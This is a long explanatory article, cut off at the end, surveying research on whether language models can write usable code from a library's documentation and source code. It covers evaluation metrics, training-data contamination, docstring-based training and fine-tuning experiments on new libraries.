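# Can a Model Trained on Library Documentation and Source Code Write Usable Code?

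## What library documentation contains and what counts as usable code

A software library is reusable code that other programs call. Programmers import libraries for tasks such as reading a spreadsheet or shuffling a dataset instead of writing their own routines. Language models that write code also use libraries, and their training text contains huge numbers of public programs that use the popular ones. Many other libraries lack such examples because they are internal to a company, new, or recently changed. For these, the available material is the source code and documentation written by the library's makers. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether a model can write working programs from that material.

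A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and methods it offers to outside programs, and programmers also call any one of these "an API". A framework goes further than a library and sets the structure that a program must fit into, but the distinction is loose. PyTorch's *TorchData* page describes PyTorch as a machine learning framework and TorchData, a set of tools for loading data, as a library within that project. Yet PyTorch's *Iterable-style DataPipes* says that anyone who writes a new step for TorchData's data streams should derive it from one prescribed base class, which is the kind of rule one expects from a framework.

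### One documentation entry, taken apart

TorchData consists mostly of "DataPipes", small components that take in a stream of data and pass on a slightly altered one. PyTorch (2022) announced the library with more than 50 of them, for jobs such as opening files, parsing text and batching. One of the simplest passes on only the first few elements of a stream. PyTorch's *Header* page documents it in a few lines, but these contain all six parts that *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists for an API's documentation.

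| Part | In the entry for Header |
|---|---|
| Name | `Header`, or `header` when a program calls it as a method |
| Signature | `source_datapipe`, and `limit: int = 10`, a whole number that is 10 unless the caller sets it |
| Description | One sentence: it passes on elements from the start of the source, up to the limit |
| Parameters | A line on each: the source stream, and how many elements to pass on before stopping |
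| Related API | `LengthSetter`, for programmers who want to set a stream's length by hand |
| Usage example | Turns the numbers 0 to 9 into a stream, calls `dp.header(3)` and gets `[0, 1, 2]` |

A program that uses Header needs little more than the last row:

```python
dp = IterableWrapper(range(10))
first_three = list(dp.header(3))
```

The source code of the same function looks quite different. A contributor to TorchData proposed a revision of it in January 2022, NivekT (2022), in *Fixing HeaderIterDP's __len__ function*, and its central loop, simplified and with the variables renamed, works like this:

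```python
def __iter__(self):
    count = 0
    for item in self.source_datapipe:
        if count >= self.limit:
            break
        yield item        # hand over one element
        count += 1
```

The loop determines what Header does with each element, but it doesn't contain the expression `dp.header(3)`. The discussion around the revision is even less relevant to a caller. It covers what length the object should report before anyone has iterated over it, and a bug that would appear with an empty source. Training a model on the source alone gives it the function's implementation, but may not give it any examples of programs that use the function.

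Documentation and source code overlap, because source files often contain docstrings (short descriptions next to the functions) and many documentation pages come directly from them. Experimenters therefore have to separate the two. To test what each contributes, *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes the docstrings from the source code before showing it to a model.

### Training data, prompt or agent

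A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, brackets, runs of spaces) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. To produce a program, the software running the model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats.

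Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen body of text, though that text can still be large. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made OpenAI's Codex by fine-tuning GPT models of up to 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. A method called LoRA takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. For one library, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, fine-tune on pairs of a requirement r and a program y that fulfils it, and minimise −Σ log p(y | r), a sum that shrinks as the model gives the right programs a higher probability. Prompting does not change the weights. Text placed before the request changes the probabilities for that answer only.

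The question of whether a model can write usable code from documentation and source code has three readings. If the documents are training data, the model has to store their content in its weights and then write code given only the task. If they go into the prompt, the weights need not change. The experimenter either supplies the documentation for exactly the APIs needed, which papers call the "oracle" condition, or uses a search program to retrieve passages that seem relevant. In the third reading, the model is a coding agent that can look things up, run its code and try again after an error. *EVOR* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built an early loop of this kind, with up to 30 rounds of searching, writing and running code per task.

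An answer under one reading of the question does not carry over to the others. A model that gains nothing from training on a page may do well with the same page in its prompt, and an agent may manage with poor documentation because error messages supply the missing information. The approaches can also be combined, as when Liu and colleagues fine-tune models and then test them with and without the documentation in the prompt.

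### From code that parses to code that a project accepts

"Usable" also needs a careful definition. Suppose the task is to use TorchData to return the first three elements of the stream `dp` from the example above, and the test compares the result with `[0, 1, 2]`.

| Generated line | Parses | Runs | Calls TorchData | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list(dp.header(3)` | no | – | – | – |
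| `list(dp.header(maximum=3))` | yes | no | – | – |
| `list(range(3))` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `list(dp.header())` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `list(dp.header(3))` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The opening line lacks a bracket, so a parser rejects the program before any of it runs. `maximum` is an invented parameter, so Python stops with an error when it reaches the call. The mistake in `dp.header()` is subtler because the program still runs, but it uses the default limit of 10 and returns all ten numbers. Zhang and colleagues report both the share of programs that run and the share that work, and count a program as running if it gets through the test inputs without raising an error.

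The program `list(range(3))` gives the right answer without calling the library, so it passes a test that checks only the output. Liu and colleagues therefore monitor the run, and a program passes only if it calls the API in question and makes the same calls to it as the reference solution. However, a program that reaches the right result through a different function of the same library will fail this check.

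Most of the field judges correctness by unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Chen and colleagues argued for them in 2021. Earlier work had scored programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, but many different programs can do the same job, and wrong programs from Codex often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Unit tests can also misjudge code, because a few inputs can miss a bug and a test can be too narrow. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of part of a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The audit covered problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The share among all 500 is presumably lower, since the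 audit chose problems that were more likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

Code can pass its tests and still be unusable to the people who would have to maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They objected to style and departures from the project's standards, but also to changes that broke other code or failed to fix the problem. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR scaled its scores to allow for this.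 After that adjustment, the acceptance rate still averaged about 24 percentage points below the rate of passing tests. The size of the gap may well have changed since, because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The agents also had only one attempt each and no chance to respond to review. Nearly all the experiments on library documentation test the code but don't have maintainers review it.

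### The pass@k score

A model that picks its tokens partly at random writes a different program each time, so one attempt per task is a noisy measurement. The usual remedy is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests of a task. Chen and colleagues gave it its standard form. The model writes n programs for a task, c of them pass, and

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

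where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If n = 10 and c = 3, then pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. The ten programs can form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵ instead gives about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because it treats the 30% measured on ten programs as the model's exact success rate.

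The same model therefore scores 30% or 92% depending on k, and the higher score applies to someone who already has tests to find a passing program among the five. Without tests, the extra attempts are much less useful. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Codex on correct standalone functions, and it produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of their problems. When they had to pick one of the 100 without running it, and chose the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, the share fell to 44.5%. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a programmer who accepts the first suggestion.

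### Why "unseen" is hard to guarantee

All of this assumes that the library was not already in the model's training data. If it was, a good score may reflect other people's programs that the model saw in training and have little to do with the documentation. A library released after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, should be safe. Companies can't publish their private code as a benchmark, so researchers have mostly used recent public libraries instead, and they have used TorchData the longest. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) introduced the first tests on it, a set of 50 hand-written problems.

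Published release dates for TorchData differ. Zhang and colleagues give December 2021, while Zan and colleagues give May 2022. The piwheels *torchdata* page lists a first pre-release on 2 December 2021, which the developers later withdrew, and version 0.3.0 on 10 March 2022, the day PyTorch announced the public beta. NivekT's revision of Header was already under discussion on GitHub in January 2022. For models trained on GitHub, the relevant date is when the code became public, which can be months before any official release.

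A few months hardly mattered for the models of 2022, whose training data, according to Zan and colleagues, predated TorchData. They matter even less for later models, which have had years of TorchData code, and the benchmark itself, to train on. Su and colleagues ran CodeLlama, an open model from 2023, on the TorchData problems without any documentation, and it solved 54.0%. It solved 80.2% on a companion benchmark for Monkey, a version of the popular data library pandas with its vocabulary replaced. For example, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and `isin` became `iscontain`. An earlier Codex model had solved only 3.4% of the Monkey problems, also without documentation. A better model might guess a few of these synonyms, but hardly enough to solve four problems in five. Su and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama trained on both benchmarks, which had been on GitHub since 2022. They had no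 training data to inspect, so this is an inference from the scores, but the Monkey score in particular makes it a strong one.

Writing new problems only partly solves this. *ExploraCoder* (December 2024) still used TorchData as its unseen library, with 100 new problems that each need 8 to 14 APIs. No model could have memorised the answers in advance, but a recent one could easily have trained on TorchData's documentation and on programs that use it. The tests also measured skill with TorchData's DataPipes, which PyTorch had by then marked as obsolete and scheduled for deletion.

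A score above zero can also mislead because a program can solve a task without using the library. Zhang and colleagues switched to two libraries first released in 2024 to avoid the TorchData problem. They found that models still solved some tasks without documentation, but some of those programs rebuilt the needed function in ordinary code instead of using the library.

Newer libraries are unseen only until the next generation of models has trained on them. Su and colleagues instead altered existing libraries, because a real update might already be in some model's training data. They renamed functions in SciPy and TensorFlow, merged pairs of them and added new classes. Liu and colleagues select tasks separately for each model. They sample three solutions to every task without documentation and keep the task only if all three fail. A strong model must then solve it with the documentation,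 which removes tasks that are impossible or broken. The filter can be run again for every new model, but it detects only failure, and a model may fail on a library that was in its training data. It also pushes the score without documentation towards zero by construction, so documentation will improve results more on these tasks than on a programmer's ordinary mix of work.

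## Learning from pairs of descriptions and functions

A function and its docstring can serve as a training example, because the docstring describes a task and the function's body is one solution to it. Public code contains millions of these pairs, and a program can collect them, so no one has to write new exercises. Training on them teaches a model to turn descriptions into code. This is only part of what a model needs to use an unfamiliar library, because a program that uses a library mostly calls functions that someone else has already written.

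### The two training objectives

To collect the pairs, a parser converts each source file into a tree that shows its structure. An extraction program then finds the functions in the tree and cuts each one into a signature, a docstring and a body. A small example, shortened from one of the problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for testing Codex, is

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
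    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

Call the signature s, the docstring d and the body b. A model that learns to write code from descriptions minimises

L_code = −Σ log p(b | s, d),

and a model that learns to write descriptions from code minimises

L_doc = −Σ log p(d | s, b),

where both sums run over all the functions in the training set. Here log p(b | s, d) is itself a sum, with one term for each token of the body given everything before it.

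Suppose the model has reached `return [i +` and gives the correct next token, `1`, a probability of 0.6. This token adds −log 0.6, or about 0.51, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. Phrases like "incremented by 1" regularly come before code like `i + 1`, so over many functions the model can lower its loss by using the docstring. The model can also be trained in the other direction, to predict the description from the code. "Add one to every element" would describe `incr_list` just as well, but the loss falls only when the model gives a higher probability to the wording the programmer chose.

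Training on whole Python files already trains a model to generate code from descriptions, because the docstring comes before the function body and the model always predicts what comes next. Python files rarely have a docstring after the code it describes. Chen and colleagues found it difficult to get Codex to write docstrings for existing code, and trained a separate model to do it on examples with the docstring moved after the code.

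### From translation scores to working functions, 2017 to 2021

An early collection of this kind is Miceli Barone and Sennrich's *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings* (2017), with 150,370 functions from GitHub. They trained translation software on it to convert between English and Python, and scored the output with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 based on the short runs of tokens that a text shares with a reference text. The software scored 13.8 when writing docstrings and 10.2 when writing code. Earlier systems had scored between 60 and 85 on other datasets, but one of those consisted of highly repetitive code for trading-card games.

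Miceli Barone and Sennrich also had 161,630 functions without docstrings. They used their code-to-docstring model to generate docstrings for these functions, added the artificial pairs to the real ones and trained the code-writing model again. This technique, called back-translation, raised the code-writing model's score from 10.2 to 10.9.

Two years later, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, released a much larger corpus with about 2.3 million documented functions in six programming languages and another 4 million without documentation. They built it for code search, where a user types a phrase to find a matching function. To make the descriptions look more like search phrases, they cut each one to its first paragraph, which removed longer explanations of arguments and return values that a programmer often needs to call the function. They also warn that some of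 the comments no longer matched the code.

In *PyMT5*, Clement, Timcheck and colleagues (2020) collected 26 million Python functions, of which 7.7 million had docstrings. They trained one model with 374 million weights to produce any missing part of a function from the others. For example, it might have to write the body from a signature and docstring, or both the signature and body from the docstring alone. They included the docstring-only exercises because a name like `incr_list` reveals most of what the function does, and a model that always sees the name may learn to ignore the description.

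PyMT5 scored 10.6 BLEU on writing functions, against 5.6 for a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on the same kind of data. About 94% of its functions were valid Python, compared with 86% for GPT-2. It also scored 20.2 on the 2017 test set, where Miceli Barone and Sennrich had reached 10.9. Clement and colleagues considered whether PyMT5 scored higher because some of those test functions had been in its training data. However, it wrote worse docstrings for the 2017 functions than for its own test set, which is evidence against that explanation. Neither team ran the generated functions, so the scores don't measure how many worked.

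All these pairs connect a description with an implementation. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating External Knowledge through Pre-training for Natural Language to Code Generation*, instead used documentation to pair descriptions with calls. They generated several calls from each signature in the reference pages for Python's standard library by including or leaving out the optional arguments. The description for each call combined the first sentence of the entry with the first sentence that mentioned each argument in the call. For TorchData's Header, this procedure would produce one call with a limit and one without. They obtained about 13,000 pairs from the standard library.

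Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on these pairs and 100,000 others from the question site Stack Overflow, then fine-tuned it on 2,179 hand-checked examples. With the Stack Overflow pairs alone, the model scored 28.1 BLEU, and adding the documentation pairs at first lowered this to 27.8. This was probably because documentation covers a library evenly, while programmers use some parts much more than others. The module `curses`, for controlling text terminals, had 178 entries, while the far more popular `json` had 17.

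They corrected for this by searching the documentation pairs for the closest match to each real example and counting how often each pair came up. They then drew training pairs with probability

P(y) ∝ freq(y)^(1/τ),

where freq(y) is the count for pair y. With τ = 2, their best setting, a pair that came up 100 times was ten times as likely to enter the training set as one that came up once. The score rose to 30.7. With both outside sources, the share of API calls that the model got right increased from 31.5% to 36.8%.

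The remedy depends on thousands of real examples of people using the library, which don't exist for a library that has just come out. Xu, Jiang and colleagues left that case to future work, and suggested that a library's developers could estimate how often people would need each function. Even for the standard library, the documentation did not supply everything the model needed. Asked to open a file for writing, the original model produced `open('f.txt', 'f.txt')` and the improved one produced `open('f.txt', 'w')`. The documentation for `open` gives reading as the default mode, so the researchers attributed the `'w'` to the Stack Overflow examples. They thought the model may have learned the order of the arguments from the documentation.

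Chen and colleagues replaced BLEU with tests that run the code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems, each with a signature, a docstring and an average of 7.7 unit tests. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none and the largest Codex model solved 28.8%. Codex had trained on whole files, which also contain scripts, classes and configuration, so Chen and colleagues assembled a second training set of standalone functions with descriptions. About 10,000 problems came from programming-contest and interview-practice sites. Another 40,000 came from open-source projects, where they recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's tests ran. They discarded problems that Codex failed in all 100 attempts, because the description might be too vague to follow. Further training on the remaining pairs raised the score to 37.7%.

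Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code by putting each docstring after its solution. Unit tests can't check a docstring, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand and accepted those that specified the function accurately and uniquely. The model got 20.3% right, compared with 32.2% for the code-writing model at the same sampling temperature. It often left out a detail, such as a rule about decimal places, or used the function's name to invent a task that didn't match the code. One of its docstrings read "I just found this function online." Chen and colleagues suggest that the training docstrings may have been poor because developers spend less time on them than on code.

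### BatCoder and training on code alone

Good pairs are still scarce. *Code2Doc* (Karaman and Akarsu, 2025) started with 52,069 documented functions from more than 30 widely used projects and kept 13,358 of them, or 25.6%. The filters removed duplicates and very short or long functions as well as poor descriptions, so the share with acceptable documentation is higher than 25.6%. But they also removed every description with an executable usage example, because such examples are often outdated or wrong. A corpus that passes strict quality checks can therefore have no examples of the functions in use. This corpus was designed for models that write documentation, which need such examples less than models that have to call the functions.

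In *BatCoder*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced all the human descriptions in a dataset based on CodeSearchNet with ones the model wrote itself. The model writes eight descriptions of each function. Each must contain an explanation, at least one example of input and output, and the function's signature. The model then tries to rebuild the function from each acceptable description, without seeing the original code.

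A separate program compares the rebuilt function c′ with the original. It looks at which parts of the code depend on which others, and gives a similarity S(c, c′) between 0 and 1. The rewards are

R_code = S(c, c′) and R_doc = S(c, c′) × V,

where V is 1 for a description in exactly the required format, 0.5 for one with superfluous text and 0 for an unusable one. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the model described `incr_list` as "changes a list", the rebuilt function might sort the list or reverse it, and both the description and the code would get a low reward. "Adds 1 to each element" would probably lead back to something close to the original.

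BatCoder builds on back-translation, but Miceli Barone and Sennrich had used their artificial docstrings without checking their quality. Chen and colleagues had tried a related check on finished programs. They chose the candidate from which their docstring model was most likely to recover the original description. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than choosing the program with the highest average token probability.

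Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general-purpose open model from 2024. They tested both on HumanEval, on another set of short Python problems called MBPP, and on versions of these two sets with many more tests, marked with a plus. For Ruby and Go, they used translations of the Python problems. The scores are pass@1 in percent.

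| Test | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| MBPP | 73.0 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| MBPP+ | 62.2 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Ruby | 0.0 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| Go | 33.8 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 39.0 |

The Python gains are small, but they appear in both models on all four tests. On HumanEval, the 7B model solved three more problems out of 164.

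Ruby improved the most, and it has the fewest documented functions in CodeSearchNet, about 57,000 compared with 504,000 for Python. The model solves 74% of HumanEval in Python, so it could probably write at least some of these functions in Ruby. It more likely scored zero because it often failed to continue the prompt in the form the test required. BatCoder's descriptions have much the same layout as the test problems, with an explanation, sample inputs and outputs, and a signature at the end, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

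Format can't explain all of the improvement, however. Xu, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3B model in the ordinary way on descriptions that the untrained model had written in the same layout, and it scored 6.2% on Ruby, compared with 10.6% with the full method. When they rewarded only the code and stopped training the descriptions, it scored 1.9%.

The reward encourages the model to describe a function's steps, which makes its descriptions less suited to library documentation. For example, one of the Ruby functions logs a user into a website during a test. After training, the model's description lists the steps: open the login page, fill in the email address and password, and click the button. This is very useful to someone rewriting the function, but much less so to someone who only wants to call it. The comparison never runs the rebuilt code, so a correct function with a different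 structure can score lower than a near copy with a bug.

### Implementing a function and calling one

A training pair made from the source of TorchData's Header would teach a model to write the counting loop. But a user of TorchData needs the model to recognize when a task calls for Header and to connect the call to what comes before and after it. Liu and colleagues' benchmark separates these kinds of knowledge into usage examples, an explanation of how the function works, and the implementation code.

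The separation isn't perfect, because the body of one function usually calls others. Miceli Barone and Sennrich reproduce a function from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, `_intercept_dot`, whose body calls `safe_sparse_dot`, another function from the same library. The underscore at the start of `_intercept_dot` marks it as internal by Python convention. A library's source therefore shows some of its functions in use, but by the library's developers and for their own purposes. Training pairs can also turn calls into implementation problems. When Chen and colleagues recorded functions in running projects, they also recorded calls to imported libraries, and used these to create problems in which the model had to write the library function itself.

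How well skill at implementing functions carries over to calling them depends partly on how well a model can combine operations, and Codex was weak at that. Chen and colleagues built artificial docstrings by chaining simple text operations from a set of 13, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the largest model's success rate by a factor of two to three.

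*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether models can call functions. It paired each HumanEval problem with a harder one that can use the first problem's solution, so the model has to write a function and then call it. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of the original problems and 76.2% of the extended ones. Missing knowledge of an API can't explain the drop, since the model had just written the function it needed to call. But the extended problems are also harder in themselves. A single worked example in the prompt raised o1-mini's score on them to 84.8%, so some of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar format.

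Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 65.9% to 92.7% on HumanEval, but only from 61.6% to 70.1% on the extended problems. A much smaller model from the same family, with 1.5 billion weights, rose from 43.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval and fell from 37.2% to 33.5% on the extended problems. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well have a smaller gap. Still, the results suggest that training on descriptions and solutions can make a model much better at writing a function but little better at building on one.

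For libraries that are actually new, the best comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same models on HumanEval and on two test libraries from 2024: ndonnx, which does array calculations, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. The ndonnx tasks need an average of 4.6 different APIs, and the numba-cuda tasks need 6.7. The models had no documentation, and the scores are again pass@1 in percent.

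| Model | HumanEval | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 23.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71.9 | 20.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 15.9 | 8.1 |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, which is some evidence that general skill carries over, though three models is a very small sample. Size also helps. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights solved 35.9% of the numba-cuda tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion solved 30.0%, though some of the successful programs did not use the library.

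Without documentation, the models had to guess the functions' names, so the low scores do not show that they were bad at calling functions. On average, the three smaller models used only 21% of the required functions on ndonnx and 26% on numba-cuda. According to *Learning from Execution* (2026), even a model that finds the right APIs in the documentation may mishandle how the output of one call feeds into the next, or choose the wrong overall steps. Docstring pairs from the library's own source give little practice in either. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the small models on the libraries' source code, the models' scores fell below those in the table.

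## Training a model on one library's own documentation and source code

The most direct way to teach a model a library is to train it on the library's existing documentation and source code. Zhang and colleagues tried this with only the source code of the libraries ndonnx and numba-cuda. Each training prompt named the library and gave one API's full name, signature and docstring, and the model had to write its implementation. They then asked the trained model to write programs that use the library, with no documentation in the prompt.

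The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open models from 2024 that had little prior knowledge of either library. Given only an API's name, Qwen produced its exact signature 0.22% of the time for ndonnx and 7.32% for numba-cuda, and Llama did worse on both. All scores in the table are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model and library | Passes the tests, before | after | Runs without an error, before | after |
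|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ndonnx | 23.37 | 19.76 | 28.52 | 21.95 |
| Qwen, numba-cuda | 16.04 | 2.41 | 26.74 | 5.19 |
| Llama, ndonnx | 15.86 | 5.56 | 23.14 | 6.27 |
| Llama, numba-cuda | 8.13 | 1.34 | 22.78 | 2.83 |

Training on the source code made both models worse at using both libraries. Even with five attempts per problem, Qwen's success rate on numba-cuda (pass@5) fell from 39.51% to 9.11%.

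The lack of improvement is not very surprising, because a model trained on pairs of docstrings and functions gets practice implementing an API but little practice calling it. The prompt also contains the function's name and parameters, so the model can copy them without having to recall them.

That explains why a model might learn nothing useful, but not why it would get much worse. Zhang and colleagues trained the models only lightly, using LoRA and a single pass over the data in batches of 16. If they made one pair per API, they updated the weights only about 11 times for ndonnx, which has 179 APIs, and 45 times for numba-cuda, which has 725. That difference would fit the heavier losses on numba-cuda. The share of programs that ran also fell steeply, which wouldn't happen if the models had just replaced calls to the library with working code in ordinary Python. Perhaps the models imitated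 library code, which relies on internal helper functions that a standalone program doesn't have.

### KOCO-Bench: documentation, source and examples together

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the documentation, source code and usage examples of 11 frameworks in fields such as reinforcement learning and software agents. The corpus for each framework averages 77,000 lines, and the largest has about 400,000. Most of the frameworks date from March 2024 or later, just after the training data ends for the main test model, again Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

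The coding test comes from 25 real projects that other developers built on these frameworks. Jiang and colleagues picked 131 central functions from the projects, averaging 52 lines each. The model receives a function's description and signature and writes its body, which must pass an average of 8.6 unit tests. For frameworks without suitable projects, the researchers wrote 107 multiple-choice questions instead.

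To make training text from a corpus, they joined all its files in random order, put a separator between files and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. The model trained on the chunks five times, learning to predict each next token. Unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it therefore also had to predict API names, explanations and example calls. But a page of documentation could end up next to an unrelated source file, and a long file could be split between chunks.

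Jiang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA and two methods that look up material during generation. One, a retrieval system, searched for matching words and put the five best passages in the prompt. The other, kNN-LM, stores the model's internal state at each position in the corpus, together with the token that came next. As the model writes, kNN-LM finds the stored states most similar to the current one and uses their next tokens to adjust the model's probabilities. All results are percentages.

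| Method | Functions that pass all tests | Average share of tests passed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5 | 13.4 | 29.7 |
| LoRA | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.7 |
| Retrieval | 7.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| kNN-LM | 6.0 | 13.3 | 25.4 |

The quiz covers frameworks for robotics and for Ascend AI processors, while the coding test covers frameworks in four other fields. The fine-tuning row in the table therefore can't establish that a model learned about a framework and still couldn't program with it. The results do suggest that training on raw files can teach a small model some facts about a framework, and that it did little for coding in the four fields where Jiang and colleagues tested coding.

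The drop from 7.5% to 6.5% is too small to count as harm. With 131 functions, one percentage point can come from one or two programs. The direction of the change also varied by field. Full fine-tuning raised the score on reinforcement learning from 3.8% to 7.3% and lowered it on software agents from 3.9% to 1.9%. It also depended on how the model picked its tokens. The table uses the most probable token at every step. When Jiang and colleagues instead sampled ten programs per function, fine-tuning raised the average success rate from 5.3% to 6.6%, and the share of functions with at least one passing program from 8.4% to 11.7%.

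The coding test is also very hard for a model working from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model, solved only 6.1% of the functions without the corpus, so a method would have to help a lot before its effect was visible. The tasks are solvable, since a coding agent built on the same model solved 34.2% with the corpus. Retrieval had an advantage over fine-tuning here because it could search the project's own code, with the target functions removed, as well as the framework's.

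Jiang and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning with chunks of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, since longer chunks might keep more related text together. The share of solved functions stayed between 6.0% and 7.0%. The average share of tests passed rose from 13.4% to about 16.5%, only slightly above the original model's score.

Fine-tuning, including with LoRA, worked less well for frameworks with larger corpora. Jiang and colleagues conclude that more material hinders learning. However, they compared different frameworks, not different amounts of material from the same one, and larger frameworks may be harder to program with. Retrieval did not perform worse for frameworks with larger corpora on the same tasks, which is some evidence against difficulty as the explanation, though the study compared only a few frameworks.

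They also trained a model on one framework and then on another, and tested it on the first. The score stayed at 7.1% when the second framework came from the same field, and halved to 3.6% when it came from a different one. These scores would match solving two functions out of 28 and then one, so the drop is weak evidence against training one model on a company's many unrelated libraries in turn. The average share of tests passed fell less, from 12.8% to 11.1%.

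### Signatures that a model memorised but couldn't recall

KOCO-Bench measures finished programs, so a low score could mean that the model never learned the API or that it couldn't use what it had learned. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) tested recall more directly. Many released models store rounded weights, and the paper's training method moves each weight only within the range that rounds to the same stored value. The released file therefore stays the same, and the new knowledge goes into a separate file. Ordinary fine-tuning might have taught the model more, because it can move the weights further.

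Liu, Lu and colleagues used cyclopts, a Python library for command-line programs, as one of their test subjects, in a version newer than the models' training data. They extracted the signatures of 67 functions and classes and first wrote each one as three listings like those on a reference page. Qwen3 models, an open family from 2025, learned the text well, with a training loss of 0.33. When asked in plain words for details such as the name of a function's second parameter, the 4-billion-weight model answered 2.7% of the questions correctly.

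They next added sentences that stated the same order in prose. For TorchData's Header, such a sentence might be "header takes source_datapipe first, then limit." None of the additions used the wording of the test questions. After training on the longer corpus, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights answered 35%, 31% and 31% of the questions correctly. Evidently, a model can learn to continue a signature listing without being able to answer a question about what it contains.

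It is less clear whether the new knowledge helps with code. Liu, Lu and colleagues gave the models the start of a call, such as `obj = cyclopts.App(`, and asked them to finish it so that only the second parameter was set. The original models did badly even on the control, which used modules from Python's standard library that were certainly in their training data. They got 0, 1 and 4 of 56 calls right, because they wrote some other plausible call instead of following the instruction. Their low scores on cyclopts therefore don't measure what they knew about it.

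An easier test compared the probability of the correct parameter name in a call with those of wrong names. The 4-billion-weight model ranked the correct name first in 14.3% of cases before training and 37.9% after, compared with 10.6% by chance. But its score on the standard library fell from 25.0% to 17.9%. Liu, Lu and colleagues leave open whether ranking names better leads to programs that run.

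In another experiment, Liu, Lu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model on eight libraries, one at a time, and had it rank the correct call against calls with the wrong signature. For seven of the libraries, the score rose by 9.5 to 12.5 percentage points. For the eighth, the popular `requests`, which the model already knew best, it rose by 2.7 points, from 31.1% to 33.8%. They infer that training adds little where a model already knows a library fairly well. This inference rests on one library and small tests. The starting score for `json` was 9.5% on one graphics card and 14.3% on another. The training loss for `requests` had the second-largest drop of the eight, so someone watching only the loss would have thought the training had worked.

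### Editing one API at a time

A whole library may be too much for a model to learn at once, and a single change to one function is an easier case. Researchers call such a targeted change a knowledge edit. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT look for the layers where a model stores a fact and change the weights there. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, like "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris". A function's behaviour doesn't fit that form well, so *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) considers these methods inapplicable to code.

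In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages. In one change, NumPy's `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort an array, gains a `reverse` parameter for descending order. They used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each change, then tested the copies on 670 problems in total, without mentioning the changes in the prompts. A program counts only if it passes every test with the changed function and fails at least one with the old version, which excludes solutions that work without the change.

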